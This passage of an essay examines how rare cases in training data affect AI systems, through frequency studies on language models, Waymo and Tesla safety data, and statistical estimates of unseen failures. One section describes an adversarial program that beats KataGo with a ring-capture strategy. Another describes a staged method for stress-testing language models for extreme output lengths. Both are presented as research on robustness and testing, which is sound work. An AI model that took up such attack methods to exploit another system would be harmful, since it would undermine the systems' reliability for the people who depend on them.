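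*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) tested the theory by estimating how a network's predictions would change without particular training examples. Besides outliers and mislabelled pictures, the networks had memorised pictures that significantly improved their accuracy on similar-looking test pictures. This fits the theory, but it shows only that rare examples help with cases very similar to them.

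### Counting concepts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five collections of captioned images. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models that recognised or generated images. Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency came with about the same gain in performance on that concept. The trend held when they took a collection of 200 million training images and removed the 50 million most similar to the test images.

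This looks like a strong reason to add rare concepts. On such a curve, one more picture helps a concept that has 100 pictures about a thousand times as much as a concept that has 100,000. But fewer deployment cases involve the rare concept, and the two effects can cancel. If accuracy on concept $i$ is $A+B\log n_i$ and concepts share nothing, then the best allocation is

$$n_i\propto q_i\,c_i,$$

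where $q_i$ is the concept's share of deployment and $c_i$ the cost of a mistake on it. This is the earlier budget formula with $b$ shrunk to zero, and when all mistakes cost the same it is exactly distribution matching. So even if the trend is entirely cause and effect, it justifies oversampling rare concepts only where mistakes on them cost more.

Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GUESSBENCH*, found a similar pattern in a Minecraft game where players guess what others have built from blocks. Given a few letters of each answer, GPT-4o correctly identified 57.8% of 500 finished builds. It was more accurate when the answer appeared more often in Dolma, a large public collection of text. The correlation was 0.85 or 0.77, depending on how they grouped the answers. Both figures compare group averages, which hide most of the variation between individual answers and tend to raise the correlation.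 Dolma is also only a stand-in for GPT-4o's training data, which OpenAI hasn't published. Common things may also be easier to build out of blocks.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued that because language models learn by predicting the next word of internet text, the probability of an answer should affect their performance even on tasks where a fixed procedure determines that answer. One test was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 13 are common online and shifts of 12 are rare, but the procedure is the same. The models of the time did much better on the common versions of at least some such tasks.

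A year later, most of that gap had gone. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. But its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers still ranged from 92% when the hidden message was likely text to 47% when it was unlikely. The gap between common and rare versions also came back on harder sorting and cipher problems. OpenAI published few details of o1's training, so the improvement could have come partly from practice on similar puzzles.

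Better instructions can also narrow the gap without any new training examples. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method that generates instructions for a task, mostly on models from 2024 and early 2025. On shift ciphers, the instructions helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones, possibly because they explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. The models evidently already had most of the ability they needed for the rare shifts.

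### Facts and rules

A shift of 12 is a rare use of a general rule, so a learner that has mastered the rule on other shifts needs no examples of this one. But nothing else in the data implies a rare fact such as an obscure painter's birthplace, so a model has to see it in training or in the prompt, or look it up. The transfer rate $t$ introduced earlier can be close to 1 for rare uses of a rule but is close to 0 for arbitrary facts, so frequency should matter far more for facts.

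*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) kept the grammar of test sentences fixed while making the words rarer. Each test pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. The benchmark covers 67 kinds of contrast, with 1,000 pairs of each at three levels of word frequency. A typical word at the rarest level was about 160 times less common than one at the most common level. Yet the accuracy of seven base models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the most common level to the rarest.

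Accuracy fell most where the answer depended on knowing a particular word. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "readjust" can take an object and "flounce" can't. On one group of passives like these, average accuracy fell from 80% to 66% as the words became rarer. But on one test of subject-verb agreement, in which a misleading noun stood between the subject and the verb, accuracy rose from 66% to 75% with rarer words, probably because they give a model fewer misleading associations to follow.

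White and Arase also gave some of the pairs to three native speakers. On contrasts where the models' accuracy had fallen, people's accuracy fell too, from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with the rarest, and they couldn't decide on about a third of the pairs with the rarest words. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two people chose the intended answer, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2. Some of the models' apparent weakness on rare words therefore came from flaws in the test and from gaps in knowledge that people share.

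Those frequencies were estimates from general English, because developers seldom reveal how often a model has seen a word. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by testing 16 small models trained on known text, half of them on 10 million words and half on 100 million. They swapped pairs of equally common words between sentences and checked whether each model scored the originals higher. For the models trained on 10 million words, accuracy on word meaning was 32 points lower for the rarest words than for the most common ones, and accuracy on agreement, such as matching "this" or "these" to a noun, was 13 points lower. For the models trained on 100 million words, the gaps were 29 and 8 points.

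How well these models learned a word depended on more than its frequency. On average, they learned a word that appeared a given number of times in the larger collection better than one that appeared equally often in the smaller collection, although its share of the text was a tenth as large. The rest of the text must have helped, so even word meanings benefit from transfer, presumably because a model that understands more of a sentence can learn more from it about an unfamiliar word. Algayres and colleagues also found that putting a training sentence containing the rare word before the test sentence raised accuracy on the meanings of the rarest words by about 5 points, without any further training.

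Models also tend to lose rare facts first when developers shrink them to make them cheaper to run. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression and perturbation*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including pruning, which deletes some of a model's numbers, and quantization, which stores them less precisely. Among the capital cities a model knew before the damage, those that appeared more often with their countries in Dolma tended to survive more damage, with a median correlation of 0.42. For the answers to science questions, the correlation was 0.38. When the model only had to find a code that was already in the prompt, the correlation was 0.08.

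Frequency still mattered less than the form of the answer. Across all the damage, models kept 17 points more of their original ability on the most common quarter of facts than on the rarest quarter. The difference between choosing an answer from a list and writing it out twice was 42 points. These results cover only short answers. On longer tasks, such as writing code, abilities failed in a less consistent order.

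### Failures that frequency doesn't explain

Some failures involve very common words. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 open models could use connecting words to draw conclusions about invented things. For example, if a speaker prefers wugs to daxes *because* she hates leafy vegetables, then wugs are not leafy vegetables, but if she prefers them *although* she hates leafy vegetables, then they are. On "although" and similar words, all 17 models scored about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Across 41 connecting words and phrases, accuracy had no significant correlation with frequency in Dolma. A model further trained on a larger model's worked reasoning did better with most kinds of connective, but not with words like "although".

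The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones may well handle the task. The counts also combined different uses of each word. Writers often use "although", but readers seldom have to infer from it what an unfamiliar thing is like. This use may therefore be rare even though the word is common, and a developer who counted only words would not have seen a gap. If so, the result is less of an exception than it looks.

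In other failures, the common cases seem to cause the mistake. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models follow a frequent association between short distances and walking, though they did not observe this mechanism inside the models. On 500 everyday questions with similar traps, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. In a separate test about scientists, many errors persisted even when the model had correctly answered questions about the relevant facts. More text about cars or distances seems unlikely to fix the car wash error, since the models have already learned that a car wash is for cars.

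A model that gives a wrong answer about a rare fact may still have stored that fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it in four ways, two of them in reverse. For example, a model had to name the club where a band first played, and also name the band when given the club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without reasoning first. The gap between popular and obscure facts was only a few percentage points in storage but often more than 25 in recall. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

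*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested a smaller model on evidently harder facts and found that reasoning recovered much less. Reasoning raised the share of facts that Gemma 4 12B knew in English from 10.0% to 11.7%, while about 75% remained unknown. The two results are compatible, because developers almost certainly train on Wikipedia and a large model can store more of it. Better recall may help more than added text when a model has stored a fact, but reasoning is mostly wasted on facts it never stored.

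### Adding the rare cases

A correlation between frequency and accuracy doesn't show how much added examples would help. Suppose accuracy falls 10 points with each tenfold drop in frequency, but 6 of those points are lost because rarer concepts are also harder to recognise. A developer who collected ten times as many pictures of a rare concept would then gain 4 points, not 10. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews other factors that accompany rarity. Tokenisers often break rare names into many pieces. Common settings for generating text also discard unlikely words, which can rule out a correct rare answer that the model had given some probability. The only way to tell these causes apart from a shortage of examples is to change the training data and keep everything else the same.

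*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested the effect of frequency by training existing models further on invented biographies. The experiment varied only how often each of two candidates appeared with certain keywords, starting from the same model each time. Afterwards, the models favoured the candidate that had appeared more often with the keywords, whether or not it was the right answer, so frequency has an effect of its own. But the effect was about ten times as strong in a Ministral model as in a Llama model.

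The best evidence on rare tasks comes from *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), which inserted two artificial tasks into the training text of OLMo, a language model whose training data are public. One task was comparing values, and the other was addition that wraps around, as on a clock. Each version of the text contained new instances of a task at a fixed frequency. Only the larger models learned the tasks when they were rare. How many examples are enough therefore depends on the model, and a larger model can sometimes substitute for more coverage.

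How well a model recalls rare facts also depends on other details of training. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that training with very low-precision numbers, which saves computation, slows the learning of rare facts. In one set of small models trained at ordinary precision, recall of facts that had appeared eight times ranged from 58% to 84%, depending only on the random seed. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a model's knowledge during training and found that the model generally recalled frequent facts better. But between two checkpoints, it forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned some that had appeared at most ten times.

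It is hard even to identify the examples that matter in ordinary training text. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) found documents that seemed relevant to a question, changed them and repeated that stretch of training. One experiment looked for documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital. The results supported the link between such mentions and what a model learns, but these documents didn't fully explain the model's abilities. Adding text that merely mentions the right names may therefore improve a model less than the correlations suggest.

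Models can sometimes learn a rare case from related, more common ones. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) studied phrases such as "a lovely three days", in which "a" unusually comes before a plural. Small models trained on text with every such phrase removed still learned the pattern. Their success depended on related constructions that remained in the text.

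## Can driverless cars ever meet every rare case in training?

Developers who want to add rare cases to a language model's training text struggle to tell which documents matter. The task is easier in driving, where coverage should be most likely to work. A car's cameras record the scenes it drives through, mistakes usually show up in the recording, and companies have spent well over a decade collecting the scenes their cars handle badly.

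### The fleet-data loop

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's AI work on driver assistance from 2017 to 2022. At a 2019 event for investors, he explained how his team handled a bicycle on a rack at the back of a car. The network detected a car and a bicycle, but for driving purposes they were one object. People labelling random footage would rarely see this, so the engineers requested more examples from Tesla's fleet.

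The loop starts with a failure, such as a driver taking over from the software, or a new version running silently in the background (Tesla calls this shadow mode) producing output that doesn't match what the driver does. Engineers then write a trigger, a small program that picks out roughly similar scenes, and send it to customers' cars, which upload the clips that match. People label the clips, in this case by drawing one box around the car and its bicycle. The engineers retrain the network on the larger data set and send out the new version, often in shadow mode first, to see where it still fails. In a 2021 talk, Karpathy said that for one network his team had used 221 triggers and repeated the loop seven times, which gave them a million ten-second clips.

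Suppose a scene turns up once in a million miles and the network needs 1,000 examples of it. Labellers working through random footage would have to watch a billion miles of video. If a trigger catches the scene reliably, and one in five of the clips it saves shows the scene, they need to watch only 5,000 clips. The cars still have to drive the billion miles, but Tesla's customers cover that distance in their normal driving.

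The loop only helps with failures that somebody notices. The model must also generalize to some extent, because the next bicycle rack will differ from the thousand in the data.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has far fewer cars, but they drive all day. Waymo (2026) equates 220 million driverless miles with more than 250 human lifetimes behind the wheel. The fleet has reportedly driven 4 million miles a week, which is four or five lifetimes of driving. Something that happens to a typical driver once in a lifetime therefore happens to the fleet several times a week.

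### The march of nines

In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, Karpathy called progress in self-driving a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. He thinks each further nine takes the same amount of work. By his rough count, Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

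Whether he is right depends on how many kinds of failure there are at each level of rarity. Suppose 20 kinds each happen about once in 10,000 miles, another 20 once in 100,000 miles, another 20 once in a million, and so on. The first 20 cause 90% of all failures, so fixing them adds a nine, as does fixing each later batch. Each nine takes 20 repairs, but the fleet has to drive ten times as far to find each new batch. Suppose instead that each rarer batch contains ten times as many kinds: 20, then 200, then 2,000. Every batch then causes as many failures as the last. With five such batches, fixing the first 20 kinds removes only a fifth of the failures, and removing the next fifth takes 200 repairs.

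Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless cars and compares them with those of human drivers in the same areas. Each row here includes the miles in the rows above it:

| Driverless miles | Crashes with serious injury or death | Crashes with an airbag deployment | Crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
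| 271 million (to June 2026) | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

One more nine would take Waymo from 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers to about 98% fewer. If Waymo had gained it right after the first 170 million miles, the cumulative figure would now be about 88%, but it is still 82%. This suggests that more driving doesn't bring more nines by itself, though it doesn't refute Karpathy, since nobody outside Waymo knows how much work went into those miles.

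The injury figure may also be a poor measure of progress. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and 88 of its roughly 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. If the robotaxi was usually the car in front, better driving could have prevented only some of them. The figure for serious crashes has improved, but it is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

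Even at the bottom of that range, Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on the roads compared. However, the human benchmark excludes freeways, and analysts caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Crash rates also exclude mistakes that hurt nobody. The best public evidence of those mistakes comes from safety recalls.

### Repairs that did not last

Waymo programs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights wrongly registered that they were blocking it and drove on. Waymo described the repair in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. According to the report,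 the first known case happened on 22 September, engineers found the cause in October, and every affected car had new software by 17 November.

More footage of school buses might not have prevented this fault, which appeared only when engineers changed something else. Covering a case once is therefore not enough, and developers have to retest old cases after every change. It is also unclear whether the repair worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars in November 2026 because most of the school-bus incidents had happened after the fix.

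Waymo had more trouble with freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving and rewrote parts of the software. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

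*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy.

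The filing lists 13 events over 38 days in the spring, and another 11 occurred over 40 days in the autumn. These counts don't show that the repair failed, because Waymo's freeway mileage may have grown. If it had doubled, the rate per mile would have fallen by more than half. Waymo also reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. Still, its engineers had worked specifically on this kind of scene, and a teenager with a few dozen hours of practice would seldom get it wrong.

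The filing for the spring recall gives two causes, which need different fixes. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and more pictures of cones and signs might fix that. Others gave too much priority to avoiding a different hazard. Fixing that would require training scenes with competing hazards, or a rule written by engineers for choosing between them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. While engineers worked on a repair, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's reply. Narrowing the operational design domain this way protects people without waiting for training data, but only from hazards the company can forecast or map.

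### Making the missing cases

Some scenes are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on real roads, so engineers simulate them. They can turn one recorded near miss into thousands of variants by adding a pedestrian, moving a parked van or making the car ahead brake later. Nobody has to label the objects by hand, because the simulator already has their positions. But simulated images differ from real ones, and simulated people behave only in ways that their programmers thought of.

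One answer to the first problem is to make the simulator vary widely. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated pictures with random colours, textures, lighting and camera positions. Few of the pictures looked realistic, so the training data matched deployment badly. But the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, presumably because the pictures varied so much that the real table was just one more variation. The experiment dealt with differences in appearance, though, and random colours won't teach a car what a police officer's wave means.

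Testers can also use simulators to measure how often rare failures happen. Suppose another driver swerves dangerously in one encounter in 100,000. A tester can make it happen in one simulated encounter in ten and count each resulting crash as a ten-thousandth of a crash. This is importance weighting again, and it suits testing better than training because a tester only needs an average, while in training the weights' effect can fade as the network learns. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to attack at the moments that mattered most. They reported that this sped up safety testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The accuracy of the result depends on how well the tester estimates how often real drivers do such things.

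An engineer with a simulator still has to decide what to simulate. Coverage-driven verification, a method that car companies borrowed from chip design, makes the choice systematic. Engineers first define the dimensions of a scenario, such as weather, lighting and type of road, and list the values that each can take. A program then generates random scenarios, other programs check whether the car behaved properly in each, and a running tally shows which combinations the tests have not yet reached. (Some engineers have proposed the same method for training AI systems to behave well.)

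The number of combinations grows quickly as dimensions are added. Six dimensions with 4, 5, 3, 6, 3 and 10 values give 10,800 full combinations. Engineers therefore often begin with pairs of values, of which there are only 383. Each scenario covers 15 pairs, so about 60 well-chosen scenarios could come close to covering them all. Twenty dimensions of five values each give about 95 trillion combinations but only 4,750 pairs.

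One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 followed a collision at an intersection. As Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes it, a car followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. A tally that crossed the type of traffic control with the car's view of it might have looked like this, with invented numbers:

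| Traffic control | View | Scenarios tested | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones | Clear | 900 | 3 |
| Cones | Partly blocked | 35 | 4 |
| Police officer | Clear | 400 | 2 |
| Police officer | Briefly blocked | 0 | Unknown |

Neither problem shows in the overall failure rate of 0.7%. The car fails 11% of the time when something blocks part of its view of the cones, so the engineers should collect or simulate more training scenes of that kind. For the officer who disappears from view, they should run tests before spending anything on training.

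The tally can only include dimensions that somebody has thought of. If the engineers had recorded whether the car could see the officer but not whether the view changed halfway through, the last row would not exist and the table would look complete. Testing all pairs also leaves out failures that need three conditions at once. The method is still useful because it replaces a general claim of extensive testing with a list of what nobody has tested.

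### How much is still missing?

Logs contain some information about cases that are not in them. Suppose a company has sorted 10,000 incidents into kinds, and 200 of them are the only one of their kind. Pick one of the 10,000 at random and pretend that it hasn't happened yet. The chance that its kind is missing from the other 9,999 is 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The next real incident is in almost the same position, so the chance that it will be of a new kind is also about 2%. In general,

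$$\Pr(\text{next incident is of a new kind})\approx\frac{N_1}{n},$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ the number of incidents. This is the Good-Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It gives the right answer in the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, where about 47 subtypes appeared exactly once: the subtypes missing from the sample made up 4.7% of deployment.

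How fast the 2% falls depends on the tail of the distribution. With the long tail of facts in Medvedev and colleagues' model, it would fall as $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of incidents, so cutting it to 0.2% would take 1,000 times as many incidents, or 10 million. With such a tail, a fleet never meets every kind of case, and each further tenfold cut would require another 1,000-fold increase in incidents.

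The estimate assumes that future incidents come from the same distribution as past ones, which stops being true when a company expands to a city with snow. Like the density ratio, it also depends on how finely someone sorts cases into kinds. A new kind of incident need not cause a crash, because a car that slows down and stops for things it doesn't recognise may handle most of the 2% well enough. In practice, safety depends largely on how well that general caution carries over to new kinds of incident.

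A related rule, which statisticians call the rule of three, applies when a test produces no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. This drops to 5% when $pn\approx 3$, so after $n$ trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, it would have to drive

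$$\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the first figure, 275 million, but they don't complete the proof. The rule requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo's count of about three serious crashes would include any fatal ones, regardless of fault. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes the same driver throughout, but Waymo keeps changing its software, and one such change introduced the school-bus fault. At 4 million miles a week, a single release would have to stay in service for about 16 months to cover 275 million miles.

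Testers can sometimes reach rare failures with far fewer trials by approaching them in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often short random prompts make a language model produce 20,000 or more tokens (word fragments). They began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth that produced the longest answers. From those they made 900 new prompts by small random changes, rejecting any change that brought the answer below that group's cut-off. Then they raised the cut-off and repeated these steps. Each round reaches an event about a tenth as likely as the one before.

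For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the cut-offs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and about a third of the last set of prompts produced answers longer than 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of such an answer is therefore $0.1^3\times 0.335$, or about 3 in 10,000. This estimate took 3,700 trials. Plain random sampling would have produced one or two such answers in that many trials, and would need about 75,000 trials to estimate the rate with a standard error of 20%.

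The method needs a score that rises gradually towards failure, as the length of an answer does, so it has nothing to follow when a failure has no near misses. The probabilities apply only to the artificial prompts that Eshra and colleagues generated with a small helper model, and changing the helper altered some estimates by up to a factor of about 100. The researchers present the figures as a way to compare models, not as rates of failure in use, and claim accuracy only in the range they checked against direct sampling. They suggest adding the prompts that cause failures to later training, much like Tesla's loop, but did not test this.

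### When an opponent looks for the gaps

All these estimates assume that cases arrive by chance. If an opponent is looking for weaknesses, even a very rare one matters, because the opponent can trigger it in every game. The relevant risk is then close to the worst-case risk.

The clearest example comes from the board game Go, where players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, learned mainly by playing millions of games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could beat the attacker.

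In its main strategy, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it, and loses a huge group of stones. One member of the team, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and beat top Go programs without help from a computer. Strong players seldom build such rings, so KataGo's games against itself probably included few of them, even though its training set was enormous.

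KataGo's developers then added positions from the attack to its training, in line with the coverage argument. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One repeatedly trained a new attacker and then trained KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's usual network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The added positions protected KataGo against attacks it had already met, but new attackers trained against each of the three defended programs still won most of their games.

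Most of the reliable new attacks were further versions of the ring attack. This is a bigger problem for coverage than a completely new kind of attack would have been, because it means that training on some rings carried over poorly to others. Every version depends on the fact that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group. A program that had learned this as a general rule would not need a separate example for each version.

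The attackers could play as many practice games as they liked against a fixed copy of their victim. Other road users can't practise like this against driverless cars, so the Go results don't show that the fleet-data loop is futile for driving. They are more relevant to language models, whose users can try thousands of prompts and share the ones that work.

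## Why do people need so much less data?

A beginner at Go who understands capture can see that a ring of stones is vulnerable without studying thousands of rings. In Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He thinks this is obvious and very fundamental.

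Sutskever imagines two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel guesses that the second will have the better career. Sutskever agrees, and thinks models are like the first student, only more so.

### Words and miles

Patel gives some numbers in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, for 16 hours a day, takes in

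$$2{,}000\times16\times365\times18\approx 210\text{ million words}$$

by the age of 18. Patel says that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is about 50,000 times as much at 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 times at 100 trillion. His "close to a million fold" is right only near 200 trillion. The guess of 2,000 words an hour could be out by a factor of two or three, but the gap would still be huge.

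His other example is driving, which a teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice. He says that even counting 16 years of earlier experience, the teenager has had at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed. This is harder to check because it depends on what counts as data. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles took about 11 million hours, or 120 times as long. But the million ten-second clips that Karpathy's team at Tesla collected for one network total only 2,800 hours, which is 140 times the teenager's driving practice but a small fraction of her waking life. The fleet that recorded them had driven much further, so neither count is clearly the right one.

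Both comparisons also ignore differences in skill. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is a poor driver, while Waymo's cars crash much less often than the average person. A fair comparison would count the miles a car needed before it could drive as well as a beginner, which is surely a smaller number. Language models likewise know about far more subjects than any adult. Sutskever grants that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model, but he thinks the 15-year-old's knowledge is deeper and that the 15-year-old avoids mistakes that models make.

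These corrections could shrink the gap a good deal, but they are unlikely to close it.

### Evolution and the senses

A common objection is that people don't start from nothing, because evolution shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of that much training. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but it holds only about 0.75. It has about 3 billion letters, and each carries two bits because there are four possible letters. A model with 5 trillion parameters, his rough figure for frontier models, takes up 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Patel thinks evolution instead found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which define the quantity that learning reduces. On this view, the equivalent of training a model's parameters still happens within a lifetime.

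The size of the genome is a good argument against inherited skills stored in full detail, but a much weaker one against inherited biases, which can take little information to specify and still save a lot of data. For example, a convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small detectors at every position in a picture. This takes a few lines of code, and it means the network doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately at each position.

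Sutskever suggests that evolution may have given people a small amount of very useful information. Part of it could be a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A teenager can tell that she is driving badly before an examiner says so, whereas in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until it finishes the task and gets a score. Sutskever thinks that emotions may play this role in people. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and took hours to choose his socks, though he could still talk well and solve puzzles. Sutskever also thinks that emotions may be simple enough to map out.

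Still, Sutskever doubts that inherited knowledge explains most of the gap. Evolution may have prepared us well to see, hear and move, because our ancestors needed to. But they didn't need mathematics or programming, and people learn these more efficiently than models too. He concludes that people may simply have a better way of learning. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, shash42 puts more weight on evolution. People generalise extremely well to changes in their physical surroundings but have long regarded new mathematics as the height of intelligence, as we would expect if they depend heavily on what evolution prepared them for.

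Patel also replies that even if the trillions of tokens only make up for evolution, a model that has caught up should need little data to learn new skills, as an educated adult does. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, but a model in reinforcement learning may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times. This is a good point about skills that take judgement, but it is less convincing about skills that a manual can explain, because a trained language model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the documentation once in its prompt. However, the model will need the documentation again next time unless someone saves the lesson or trains the model on it.

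Children also learn from much more than words. Patel estimates that all their sensory experience amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would reduce the gap to between 100 and 10,000 times. (Converting sight into tokens is very uncertain, and by some estimates a child's eyes take in more information than a frontier model's training text contains.) But he argues that blind and deaf people miss much of this experience and are just as intelligent. He adds that deaf people who use only signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. That may be wrong for children who grow up among fluent signers.

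Blind and deaf people show that neither sight nor hearing is essential, but people may still need some sensory experience. A blind child can learn from touch that objects are solid, fall when dropped and stay where she left them. People can probably learn many of the same things through different senses, so no single sense is necessary, and most of those billions of tokens are repetition.

### Larger models

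Larger models usually need less data to reach the same performance. Patel estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times as large as a frontier model, which could explain part of why people need less data.

The usual tool for this question is the Chinchilla formula, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

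$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens. The constants $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ come from experiments.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to $N\times D$. For a fixed amount of computation, the lowest loss comes when

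$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}}=b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}},$$

so the model term is $b/a$ times the data term, and together they equal $(1+b/a)\,B/D^{b}$. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The model term vanishes, and the developer can cut the data to $D'$ until the data term alone equals the old total:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}}=\left(1+\frac ba\right)\frac{B}{D^{b}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'}=\left(1+\frac ba\right)^{1/b}.$$

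Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and they estimated new constants from data points recovered from a published chart. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, identified a more serious problem. The formula assumes that model size and data affect the loss independently, and it makes its largest errors where one is very large and the other small. A brain, with many synapses and few words, is just such a case. Their fix is to raise the sum of the two terms to a power $k$, which they estimate from experiments. The same sum still determines the loss, so $k$ drops out of the calculation and only the fitted $a$ and $b$ matter:

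| Source of the constants | $a$ | $b$ | Reduction in data with unlimited parameters |
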